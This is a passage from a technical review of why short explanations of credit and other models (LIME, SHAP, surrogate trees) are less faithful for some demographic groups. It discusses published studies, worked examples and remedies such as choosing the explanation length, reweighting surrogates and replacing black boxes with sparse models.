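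Leaving sex out of the network also reduced the gap on Adult, from 7.8 to 6.7 points, whereas leaving out the group label had raised it sharply under simulated concept shift. The study confirms that working hours relate to income differently for men and women in these data, but it cannot vary the strength of that difference, so the Adult results do not show how concept shift changes the gap.

Covariate shift had mixed effects too. The researchers removed men who worked long hours from the training data and gradually restored them. The gap fell from 4.61 to 2.94 points for one neural network and rose from 0.50 to 2.93 for the other. The two networks differed only in whether sex was an input.

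Together with the 20.6 points that Balagopalan and colleagues measured, these results give a wide range of gaps for the same dataset, explanation method and measure:

| Explanations of neural networks on Adult, all features in use | Mean accuracy gap |
|---|---|
| Balagopalan and colleagues | 20.6 |
| *Understanding Disparities*, nationality included | 8.3 |
| *Understanding Disparities*, equal numbers of men and women | 6.7–7.8 |
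| *Understanding Disparities*, full range of working hours | 2.9 |

The networks had different sizes and training data, and LIME drew 5,000 copies per person in the first study and 1,000 in the second. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters most, but choices unrelated to the explanation's length evidently change the gap by many points.

### Fairer black boxes

Balagopalan and colleagues noticed that the fidelity gaps were largest on the Adult and law-school data, where the black boxes were least fair. The criminal-justice data do not fit this pattern. The black boxes on those data had parity gaps of about 22 points, among the largest in the study, but LIME's accuracy gaps were only 0.3 and 2.4 points.

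To test the connection, they trained fairer neural networks by adversarial debiasing. A second model is trained to predict each person's group from the network's predictions and the true outcome, and the training rewards the network for making the second model less accurate. This reduced the parity gap from 14 to 9 points on the law-school data and from 2 to 0.6 on the hospital records. They then refitted the two global surrogates. The table shows mean fidelity gaps in percentage points, before and after debiasing.

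| Dataset | Surrogate | Accuracy gap | AUROC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | Additive model | 7.3 → 1.5 | 5.2 → 1.4 |
| Law school | Decision tree | 7.4 → 0.8 | 5.8 → 7.0 |
| Hospital records | Additive model | 2.2 → 1.0 | 1.8 → 0.6 |
| Hospital records | Decision tree | 2.0 → 1.6 | 3.0 → 4.1 |

All the accuracy gaps shrank, but the decision trees' AUROC gaps rose slightly, by less than they normally vary between runs. The accuracy gaps may have shrunk partly because the predictions became less varied. On the law-school data, debiasing somewhat reduced the network's overall performance. When the researchers reduced the parity gap to about one point, the network predicted that more than 99% of students would pass, which made it almost trivial to imitate.

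The hospital records show more clearly that a fair black box can still have unfair explanations. The logistic regression had a parity gap of only 1.4 points before any debiasing, and its AUROC differed by 3.6 points between the sexes. The decision tree that imitated it had an AUROC gap of 8.1 points. None of the debiasing tests covers LIME or varies the number of features, so they don't show whether short explanations of a fairer model would have more equal fidelity.

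### How much the features reveal about the group

If two groups' features have the same joint distribution and neither model uses the group label, a surrogate with any number of features will agree with the black box equally often in both groups, apart from chance. Whether the models agree about a person depends only on her features (and, for LIME, on random sampling). Sparsity can therefore produce a gap only if the groups' features are distributed differently. Balagopalan and colleagues make a version of this argument for people with a positive outcome.

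Such differences appeared in all four datasets, where a model could predict group membership from the other features much better than chance. For the hospital records, the researchers then kept ten features that each had zero mutual information with sex, meaning that knowing a feature's value does not change the odds that the patient is a woman. Together, the ten features predicted sex with an AUROC of only 0.54. The researchers retrained both black boxes and both global surrogates on these features.

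The accuracy gaps fell to between 0 and 0.6 points, which is consistent with the argument, but the decision trees' AUROC gaps still reached 6.6 points. Balagopalan and colleagues attribute this to rare outcomes, since the black boxes now predicted death for only about 3% of patients, or roughly 32 of each sex in the test set. If the true AUROC were 90% for both sexes, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 4 points, by the same approximation as for the feature sweep. The 6.6-point gap was also the largest of several results.

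Such rare predictions also make the accuracy gaps look smaller. The test changed more than the group information, because it also cut the black box from 49 features to ten, which probably made it easier to imitate. A comparison with a black box using ten features that do reveal sex would have separated these effects.

### Why SHAP can have no gap in one study and a large one in another

Dai and colleagues compared six explanation methods on three datasets and two kinds of black box, which gives 36 combinations. The groups differed significantly in 11 of them on the test that adds noise to the features outside the top five, and in 11 by the number of attributions above 0.01, although the printed table for the second measure contains a twelfth p-value below 0.05, for SHAP on the student data. Counting from the printed p-values gives these totals for each method:

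| Method | Significant on the noise test (of 6) | Significant on the number of attributions (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 5 |
| SHAP | 3 | 4 |
| Plain gradients | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 2 | 1 |
| LIME | 1 | 1 |
| MAPLE | 1 | 0 |

Across all five tests, which also covered the stability and consistency of explanations, SHAP showed significant differences 29.6% of the time and LIME 11.1%. Balagopalan and colleagues found the opposite because they compared scores at the query point, where SHAP's local accuracy property guarantees that full explanations have a gap of zero. The noise test depends only on which features rank highest, not on the surrogate's score.

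Fidelity can also differ between groups because SHAP ranks features by how much they move a score from the average, while the noise test measures how much the score changes when features left out of the explanation are perturbed. Suppose a linear black box uses debt, with a coefficient of 0.10, and income, with a coefficient of 0.04, both in standardised units, and the explanation can include only one feature. Applicants in group A have average debts and unusual incomes. SHAP correctly selects income, because an average debt contributes nothing to the difference from the average score. The test then adds noise to debt, which typically moves the score by 0.008. Applicants in group B have unusual debts and average incomes, so SHAP selects debt, and noise in income moves the score by only 0.003. The test therefore rates group A's explanations as much worse, even though both groups' explanations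 correctly identify what produced the score. A method that ranks features by their coefficients would select debt for everybody and show no difference.

Integrated gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a reference case to the applicant, also produces contributions. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad (an average of gradients at slightly altered inputs) and MAPLE's local linear model give slopes. LIME's default version falls between the two types because its coefficients depend on which quartile a person's value is in. The methods that produce contributions account for nine of the twelve significant differences in the number of attributions, but only five of the eleven on the noise test. Three results for SHAP and one for LIME on that test are too few to show which method treats groups more equally.

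The definition of the top five features may also contribute to unequal fidelity. As written, it ranks attributions by signed value, so a feature that strongly lowers a score ranks below one that barely raises it. For a group with mostly low scores, it would then treat the most important features as unimportant.

The p-values are a poor guide to the size of any difference. Dai and colleagues split each dataset at random five times, averaged each group's results for every split, and compared the two sets of five averages. The smallest p-value such a test can normally give is 2/252, or about 0.008. It gives this value whenever all five averages for one group are higher than all five for the other, even if the gap is tiny. The five splits also reuse many of the same people, so they are not independent samples. Of all 162 tests in the study, 18.5% were significant. About 3% would be significant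 by chance if the splits were independent and the groups alike, so the differences are probably real in some settings, though the 18.5% figure overstates the strength of the evidence.

### Unequal length as an outcome

A lender that sets k = 4 caps the length of every explanation. Dai and colleagues set no such limit when they counted attributions, so any difference in length between groups came from the model and the explanation method. They argue that such a difference is not necessarily a fault, since a truthful explanation is longer for a group if the black box uses more features or has a more complicated boundary between approval and refusal for that group. However, people who read that group's explanations have more to take in.

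They treat differences in length separately from differences in fidelity, which they say always point to a problem with the explanation method. That claim is too strong, because the result of their own noise test also depends on how steeply the black box's scores change. But their argument about length holds. A lender whose model really uses more features for one group has to give that group either longer explanations or less faithful ones.

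Counting the attributions above a threshold is a doubtful way to measure how many features a model uses. Suppose one applicant has attributions of 0.030, 0.008 and 0.006, and another is twice as far from the average on every feature, with attributions of 0.060, 0.016 and 0.012. With a threshold of 0.01, the first explanation has one feature and the second has three. The model uses the same three features in the same proportions for both applicants, and the top feature accounts for 68% of the total attribution each time. A one-feature limit would therefore discard the same share of the total for everyone, even if one group's members were further from the average and so seemed to need longer explanations. An analyst who wants to know whether a limit will hurt one group more should also measure how concentrated the attributions are, for example with the Gini index.

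### Language models trained on balanced text

Dhaini and colleagues extended the question to text, using six explanation methods and five language models with 14 million to 355 million parameters. They measured faithfulness in four ways, sparsity in two, and sensitivity to small changes in the input. Of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and run, 3,647 (72.4%) showed a significant difference between male and female texts. In 54.8%, the difference was also at least a fifth of a standard deviation, which they considered a considerable effect but statisticians usually call small.

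The explanations differed between groups in length as well as faithfulness, even though no one had limited the number of words. The share of words with an attribution of at least 0.1 differed significantly in 49.5% of runs on matched sentence pairs where the model had to identify gender, 40% of runs on sentences about stereotypes, and 57% of runs on criminal-justice records. As with the loan data, length was an outcome here, so these results do not show what happens to fidelity when an analyst shortens every explanation.

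Language models learn from large collections of text that may describe men and women differently. To rule out this cause, Dhaini and colleagues trained two of the model designs, BERT and GPT-2, from scratch on only the matched pairs, which are balanced by gender. More than 80% of the results were still significant. In the published counts, the Gini index differed in 83% of runs and the share of words above the threshold in 76%. For the ordinary versions of the two models, the figures were 78% and 45%. A difference in sparsity can therefore arise without prior training on biased text.

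The researchers conclude that the explanation methods contribute to the differences, which is plausible given how much the methods disagreed about RoBERTa. But a model trained on balanced data may still treat the two groups asymmetrically. For example, it can identify gender perfectly by looking for female words and classifying every other sentence as male. Its explanations for female sentences would then concentrate on one word, while those for male sentences might have no comparable word to highlight. Unlike credit models, these models predict gender itself, so a difference between the sexes is also a difference between two predictions.

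The differences were less frequent on the criminal-justice records, where gender matters less to the prediction. Dhaini and colleagues suggest that larger models may reduce the differences there, because RoBERTa, the largest, showed fewer than the others. But their accuracy figures show that on those records RoBERTa identified none of the people who reoffended and correctly classified everyone who did not. It apparently gave every defendant the same prediction, which could also explain why it showed fewer differences.

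### Recent work on causes and measures

In their 2026 survey, Popoola and Sheppard name three causes of unfair explanations, of which *surrogate mismatch* is the most closely related to fidelity. Local surrogates fit badly where data are sparse or where the black box's scores curve sharply, and minority groups may have more of their members in such regions. The simulated concept shift produced a similar gap. However, the group with the lowest fidelity can also be the majority, as men were in the Adult data.

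*Proxy leakage* occurs when features that depend on a protected attribute, such as ZIP code or occupation, carry information about that attribute into the explanation. An explanation can contain this leakage and still be perfectly faithful if the black box uses the proxy. Proxy leakage matters more when a lender shortens the explanation, because dropping a proxy removes a feature whose average differs between groups. *Distributional asymmetry* means that equal attributions have different causal meanings in different groups. For example, a short credit history might reflect poor money management in one group and recent immigration in another. Making the surrogate match the black box more closely cannot correct this.

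The survey also describes newer measures. EDiff, from 2025, changes only a person's recorded group and compares the attributions before and after. This comparison is incomplete if other features, such as occupation, would also have differed. GESD and MESD, both from 2026, compare how much explanations change when the input changes slightly. MESD extends this to groups defined by several attributes, with a statistical correction for small groups. These measures could reveal unequal treatment that a test at the query point misses, but they compare explanations with one another rather than with the black box's outputs, and none varies the feature budget.

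### An experiment that would separate the causes

A researcher could separate sparsity from the other causes by varying both in the same experiment. The existing simulations have too few features for this, so the data would need about thirty features. The same rule would connect features and outcomes in both groups in one version of the data, while in another the rule would differ between groups, as under strong concept shift. The researcher would train a black box on each version and explain the same test cases with LIME at several values of k, keeping the copies, weights and selection routine fixed. The table shows invented results for the gap in accuracy, in percentage points.

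| | 30 features | 4 features | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule in both groups | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Different rules | 20 | 28 | 8 |

In this example, shorter explanations alone add 3 points and different rules alone add 19. Together they add 5 more than the sum of the two. If the bottom right figure were 23, the two effects would add up exactly, and a lender could deal with each cause separately. Further runs could use covariate shift or group size instead of different rules.

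The gap should be reported as one group's fidelity minus the other's, with its sign. If fidelity were 3 points lower for women when explanations used thirty features, and 3 points lower for men when they used four, the absolute gap would be 3 points in both cases and hide a 6-point change. With 50,000 test cases in each group and a fidelity of 90%, chance would produce an average absolute gap of about 0.15 points, so even small effects would be visible. Simulated cases are easy to generate, though running LIME on them takes computing time.

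Two extra runs would make the result easier to interpret. The first would draw both groups' features from the same distribution. The gap should then stay near zero at every k, and a larger gap would mean there is a mistake in the procedure. The second would retrain the black box on four features and explain it with all four. Comparing that with a four-feature explanation of the thirty-feature black box would separate the effect of leaving out features the black box uses from the effect of having few features in the first place, which the omitted-variable simulation could not do.

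An analyst can't remove concept shift from real data but can still hold the black box fixed while varying k. On Adult, it would also help to match each woman with a man who has nearly the same black-box score and repeat the sweep over k on the matched pairs. If matching removed much of LIME's 20.6-point gap even when the explanations use all the features, that part of the gap would have come from a difference in how many men and women score close to the cutoff. If the remaining gap widened at lower k, that would be better evidence that shorter explanations imitate the black box less well for one sex.

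## Ways to narrow the gap while keeping explanations short

A lender that finds lower fidelity for one group can change the length of its explanations, the way it fits the surrogate, or the black box. Changing the length is simplest, but choosing a length based only on the gap can make the explanations worse for everyone.

### Rules for choosing k

In an invented example, group A makes up 80% of applicants and group B 20%. The lender tries four values of k and records how often the surrogate and the black box reach the same decision. The last column adds the two groups' disagreement rates. The surrogate could misstate the difference between their approval rates by at most this sum.

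| k | Group A | Group B | Average | Gap | Largest possible misstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70.0% | 0 | 60 points |
| 3 | 90% | 78% | 87.6% | 12 | 32 points |
| 5 | 93% | 86% | 91.6% | 7 | 21 points |
| 10 | 96% | 95% | 95.8% | 1 | 9 points |

A lender that minimises the gap picks k = 1, which has the lowest fidelity for both groups. Compared with k = 3, group A loses 20 points and group B loses 8. Because neither group gains, the choice is open to what philosophers call the levelling-down objection to equality. Applicants' positions relative to each other may also matter when they compete for a fixed number of loans, but that supports longer explanations, since k = 10 is almost as equal as k = 1 and far more faithful. The small gap at k = 1 doesn't help an auditor much either, because k = 1 allows the largest misstatement.

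Balagopalan and colleagues raise the same objection. They cite research on fair prediction in which attempts to equalise performance tended to leave every group worse off, and they expect a similar trade-off for fidelity. They suggest choosing the explanation model with the highest fidelity for the worst-served group. If the lender uses that rule only to choose the length, it picks k = 10 here. It would usually add more features if the lender tested longer explanations, so it needs a limit on length.

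A lender could instead take the smallest k with an average fidelity of at least 85%. That is k = 3, where fidelity for group B is 78%. The rule protects a small group even less. If group B were 5% of applicants, group A alone would contribute 0.95 × 90% = 85.5 percentage points to the average at k = 3, so the lender would accept k = 3 even if the surrogate were wrong about every member of group B.

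One rule is to choose the smallest k that gives at least 85% fidelity in *every* group, which here is 5. This is the easiest of these rules to defend, because it never rewards lower fidelity and it stops adding features once each group has a tolerable explanation. The 85% minimum is arbitrary, but any minimum above 78% and up to 86% leads to the same choice. The rule still leaves a gap of 7 points between groups, and it makes members of group A read five features when three would have met the minimum.

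The lender also has to allow for chance. If it tests 1,000 applicants, only 200 belong to group B, and a measured fidelity of 86% could easily come from a true value of 82%. With a measured fidelity of 86%, it would need about 3,300 people from group B to be reasonably sure that the true value is above the minimum. At k = 10, 200 people are enough. The lender should also choose k with one set of applicants and check it with another, because the best of several noisy results tends to be higher than the true value.

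Sometimes even the longest permitted explanation is not faithful enough for one group. Suppose the lender may give at most four reasons, and k = 4 raises fidelity for group B to only 82%. The lender then has to find a better way to fit the surrogate, change the black box, or admit that its explanations fall short for group B.

### A different length for each person

The lender can add features to each explanation until its error falls below a target, instead of using the same k for every explanation. In the earlier example, the refused applicants in both groups had scores 0.30 below the base value. Four features lowered each score in group A, by 0.20, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.02, while six features lowered each score in group B, by 0.05 apiece. The table shows truncated SHAP explanations under three rules.

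| Rule | Features shown, A | Features shown, B | Error, A | Error, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features for everybody | 2 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Error of at most 0.05 | 2 | 5 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Error of at most 0.05, up to four features | 2 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

If group B makes up a fifth of applicants, explanations under the second rule average 2.6 features, whereas a single k that met the target for everyone would have to be 5.

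The second rule also needs no group labels. If every applicant's error is at most 0.05, each group's average absolute error lies between 0 and 0.05, so the gap between any two groups' average errors cannot exceed 0.05, however the lender defines the groups. By the parity theorem, the surrogate can misstate the difference between two groups' average scores by at most 0.10.

The lender must measure the error on nearby inputs as well as at the query point, because KernelSHAP with a feature limit always matches the black box at the query point. A rule that checked only that point would stop at one feature for everybody. Some surrogates will miss the target even with all thirty features, so the lender also needs a maximum length and a way to flag those cases.

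The main objection is that this replaces unequal fidelity with unequal length. Explanations now list five reasons for members of group B and two for members of group A. Dai and colleagues (2022) pointed out that this difference may be truthful, but a loan officer might skim the longer lists, and group B would then lose some of the fidelity the extra features provided.

A similar problem occurs in conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) explains that if the sets contain the right answer less often for one group, that group needs larger sets to equalise the rate. Larger sets are less informative, and the paper says they can make later decisions about the group less accurate. The lender could test whether officers understand explanations with five reasons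 as well as those with two before it decides which kind of inequality does less harm.

### Reweighting the cases that the surrogate learns from

Another approach keeps k fixed and changes how much each training case counts. Balagopalan and colleagues adapted a method called Just Train Twice to LIME. It works as follows for each applicant:

1. LIME fits a linear model to the altered copies in the usual way.
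2. The software finds the copies for which this model and the black box fall on opposite sides of the 0.5 cutoff.
3. It multiplies the weights of those copies by a constant and fits the linear model again.

If 10 of 100 equally weighted copies are on the wrong side, multiplying their weights by a constant of 5 raises their share of the total weight from 10% to 36%. The copies need no group labels, but the researchers used labels to choose the settings with the highest fidelity for the worst-served group.

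With neural networks as black boxes, this reduced the AUROC gap on three of the four datasets but made no difference on the criminal-justice data. The reduction on the Adult data was significant only at the 10% level, and gaps of 1 to 2 points remained in places, including on Adult. With logistic regression, the gaps were already small, so there was less room to reduce them. Overall fidelity did not change significantly. The paper reports these results only as plots of AUROC gaps, so it is unclear whether the method reduced LIME's 20.6-point accuracy gap on Adult. It also does not give the number of features in these explanations.

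The method may not work as well for very short explanations. If the surrogate is wrong because it lacks a feature, larger weights can adjust the coefficients of the features it has but cannot replace the missing one. They could help more if the software also chose the features again with the new weights. Every applicant gets a reweighted surrogate, so the gap between groups narrows only if the worse-served group benefits more.

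For global decision trees, Balagopalan and colleagues oversampled the smaller groups, repeating their members at random until every group had the same number of training cases. This mostly did not help. On the hospital records, oversampling looked promising with the neural network, but the gap grew substantially with logistic regression. Chance may explain part of the increase, because the logistic regression predicted very few deaths.

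Oversampling also relies on the smallest group having the least faithful explanations, which was true of only four of the eight trees in the original audit. For the other four, it would have given more weight to a group whose explanations were already better than another group's. A lender could instead give extra weight to whichever group has the lowest measured fidelity, and adjust the weights until that lowest fidelity can't be raised any further.

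Reweighting can reduce the worst group's error but raise the average error, as the earlier example of a surrogate limited to one feature shows. When each applicant counted equally, the analyst kept years with the current employer, and the surrogate had errors only for the self-employed. If each *group* counts equally, the average squared error is 0.0050 using years with the current employer and 0.00125 using business turnover, so the analyst keeps business turnover. The worst group's error falls from 0.0100 to 0.0025, but the errors are now all for employees, and the average over all applicants rises from 0.0010 to 0.00225. A second feature would remove the error for both groups.

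*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) trains surrogates to stay faithful to the model when the data shift. These surrogates lost 0% to 7% of their fidelity after a shift, compared with 13% to 19% for LIME and SHAP. Such training might narrow a gap caused by unrepresentative training data for one group, but these figures cover all cases together, not separate groups.

### A fairness penalty for LIME

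Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2021), in *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?*, proposed adding a penalty to LIME's objective. In the notation used here, the surrogate E minimises

Σ π(z) · (B(z) − E(z))² + λ₁ Ω(E) + λ₂ |D_B − D_E|

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties, and D_B and D_E are the demographic parity gaps of the black box and the surrogate. The last term is new. It penalises the surrogate for showing a different parity gap from the black box's, whether larger or smaller.

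They tried this on the COMPAS criminal-justice data, with a three-layer neural network as the black box. They plotted the average mismatch between the parity gaps against the number of altered copies. They called the results promising but presented the method as a way to start a discussion rather than a finished proposal. The plot does not show each group's fidelity or the effect of k.

This penalty differs from one on the surrogate's own parity gap, |D_E|. Suppose the black box scores one group 0.12 higher than another on average. A perfectly faithful surrogate has a mismatch of zero, so the proposed penalty does not affect it. A penalty on |D_E| would push the surrogate's gap below 0.12 and make the black box look fairer than it is.

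Even the proposed penalty can reward a less faithful surrogate. By the parity theorem, |D_B − D_E| equals |r₁ − r₀|, the difference between the groups' mean residuals. Suppose two groups are the same size, and the surrogate scores everyone in group 0 too high by 0.09 because it lacks a feature. It could score group 1 perfectly, but the penalty then equals 0.09 λ₂. If the analyst can adjust only the scores of group 1, the best choice minimises

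½ r₁² + ½ (0.09)² + λ₂ (0.09 − r₁)

for r₁ between 0 and 0.09. The solution is r₁ = λ₂ until λ₂ reaches 0.09. At that point the surrogate scores both groups too high by 0.09, the mismatch is zero, and the average squared error has doubled from 0.00405 to 0.0081. This is levelling down again, and nobody in group 0 has a better explanation.

The penalty may also have no effect if the surrogate has no information about groups. In an example from the same paper, a black box gives a positive prediction to members of the larger group when a feature exceeds 5 and to members of the smaller group, 27% of the population, when it exceeds 6. LIME's boundary fell close to 5, so it matched the black box much better for the larger group. If the feature is spread evenly from 0 to 10 in both groups, the black box gives positive predictions to 50% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller. A surrogate with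 one cutoff for everybody gives them to the same share of both groups wherever the cutoff is. Its gap between groups is therefore always zero, 10 points less than the black box's, and the penalty cannot improve the choice of cutoff. The surrogate would have to include group membership, or a good proxy for it, which would use up one of the four features.

To calculate the parity gap among altered copies, the analyst also needs to know each copy's group. The copies have a group if it is an input to the black box, but copies of an application that omits race and sex do not. A penalty on the worst-served group's squared error, calculated on real applicants for a global surrogate, would avoid this problem and would not reward lowering fidelity for the better-served groups.

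### Retraining the black box

Methods that change the black box instead of the surrogate need the cooperation of the black box's owner. For example, Zhao and colleagues' Comprehensive Fairness Algorithm trains a network so that its internal representations of the two groups are close together, both with all the inputs and with each person's most important feature hidden. They report that this made explanation quality more equal while the network still performed well. Although the method hides one feature, it does not fit a one-feature surrogate.

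*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (October 2026) trains a hate-speech classifier on 20,148 social media posts in which people had marked the words that justified their judgment. One addition to the training rewards the classifier for identifying the marked words (the "rationale"). Another is adversarial debiasing, in which an adversary tries to predict which group a post targets. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group averages for agreement between the explanations and the marked words.

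| Training | Average agreement | Gap, integrated gradients | Gap, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 0.55 | 0.058 | 0.049 |
| With marked words | 0.58 | 0.052 | 0.043 |
| With the adversary | 0.56 | 0.036 | 0.028 |
| With both | 0.59 | 0.030 | 0.020 |

The average agreement is for integrated gradients. Despite the paper's title, the adversary accounts for most of the reduction in the gap, while the marked words mainly raise the average. Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. For example, it reports a gap of 0.08 for BERT, an older model, but the scores for BERT's best and worst groups, 0.58 and 0.47, differ by 0.11.

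These results concern plausibility (agreement with human readers), not fidelity. The explanations are also not short. One of the paper's two agreement measures counts every word whose attribution is at or above the median, which is at least half the words in the post.

Popoola and Sheppard's survey includes three further methods from 2026, all of which they developed. FairX trains a model to give explanations that do not depend on group membership, FEU searches for models that balance performance with equally stable explanations, and UEF handles groups defined by several attributes at once. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) sets a related standard that the distribution of a model's Shapley values must be independent of the group. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) uses Shapley values to test whether a model is fair and to trace any unfairness to particular features.

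All of this work is about how the model treats groups. A lender that wants equal attributions has to change the model, because editing only the explanations would lower their fidelity.

LIME has many variants. The review *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) describes some that follow curved boundaries and others that adjust the size of the neighbourhood. Either kind might help a group whose scores curve sharply. But no LIME or SHAP variant from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been designed to equalise fidelity between groups, so no such variant has been tested with three, four or five features.

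### Publishing fidelity by group

If a gap remains, the lender can still disclose it. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend telling users about differences in fidelity, because no single remedy worked on every dataset. At k = 3, the lender in the first table could report that the surrogate's decision matched the black box's for 90% of group A and 78% of group B, and that, with 200 people tested, the figure for group B could plausibly be from 72% to 84%. The lender should also name the inputs used in the test, since a surrogate can match the black box at the query point but fail nearby. Burger advises analysts to keep the average over the neighbourhood but also to check the case itself and any region that matters for the explanation's intended use.

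The relevant groups need not be legally protected. Eshbaugh fitted a linear surrogate to a neural network that predicts California house prices. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 on ordinary test data and in high-income areas, but only 0.289 in the lowest-income areas. A lender that reported fidelity only by sex and race could miss a failure like this.

Printing the group's fidelity figure beside each explanation is riskier than giving it to auditors. It would reveal the applicant's group to a loan officer who is not supposed to consider it. It could also lead the officer to distrust every explanation for group B, although 78% of them match the black box's decision. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* warns that unequal fidelity can already cause people to trust a model more for some groups than for others, and printing the figure could make that worse.

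The lender could instead give officers a figure for the individual case. Under a limit of four features, the explanation for a member of group B in the second table could add, "Other factors lowered this score by a further 0.10." Officers would then know that the list is incomplete without learning anything about the group. The gap would stay the same, and researchers would need to test whether officers use the warning.

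### Replacing the black box with a sparse model

The most radical remedy is to use no surrogate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that a surrogate without perfect fidelity must be wrong about some cases, and that lenders, courts and hospitals should use models people can read directly. If the lender scores applicants with a four-feature model, that model is also the explanation, so fidelity is perfect for every group. Popoola and Sheppard also favour readable models where surrogates fit badly. They attribute the mismatch to having access only to a model's inputs and outputs, and think better engineering cannot fully remove it.

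The usual reply is that complex models are often more accurate, as Dai and colleagues note in their 2022 study. Rudin answers that the difference is often small for tabular data with meaningful features, such as loan applications. Results from the black-box models that Balagopalan and colleagues trained partly support her. The table shows how well each model predicted real outcomes and the average difference in accuracy between groups, in percentage points.

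| Dataset | AUROC, logistic regression | AUROC, neural network | Accuracy gap, logistic regression | Accuracy gap, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census | 90.1 | 90.8 | 11.1 | 11.3 |
| Law school | 88.8 | 82.9 | 16.4 | 11.7 |
| Hospital records | 80.6 | 78.4 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Criminal justice | 72.5 | 71.8 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

Logistic regression had the higher AUROC on three of the four datasets. But on the law-school data, its accuracy was much lower (78.5%, against 88.8% for the network) and its accuracy gap was larger. The networks were small and the regressions were not limited to a few features, so the comparison does not show how much performance a four-feature model would lose.

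A sparse model can move the inequality from the explanations to the decisions. If the lender's model could use only one feature and the lender chose years with the current employer, the model would ignore the business turnover of self-employed applicants. The explanations they received would be true, unlike the surrogate's, but the decisions would be less well informed than those of the original model. Logistic regression showed the same trade-off in the simulations of concept shift.

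The lender can check for this before it switches by comparing the two models' accuracy in each group. If the sparse model is about as accurate as the black box in every group, the lender has little reason not to switch. An outside auditor, though, must work with whatever model the lender uses.

Explanations of a readable model may still need shortening. If the model uses ten features, a notice with four reasons leaves out six, and those six may matter more to one group than to another. The lender can calculate exactly how much each omitted feature contributed, which is harder with a black box, but it still has to decide which four reasons to send.
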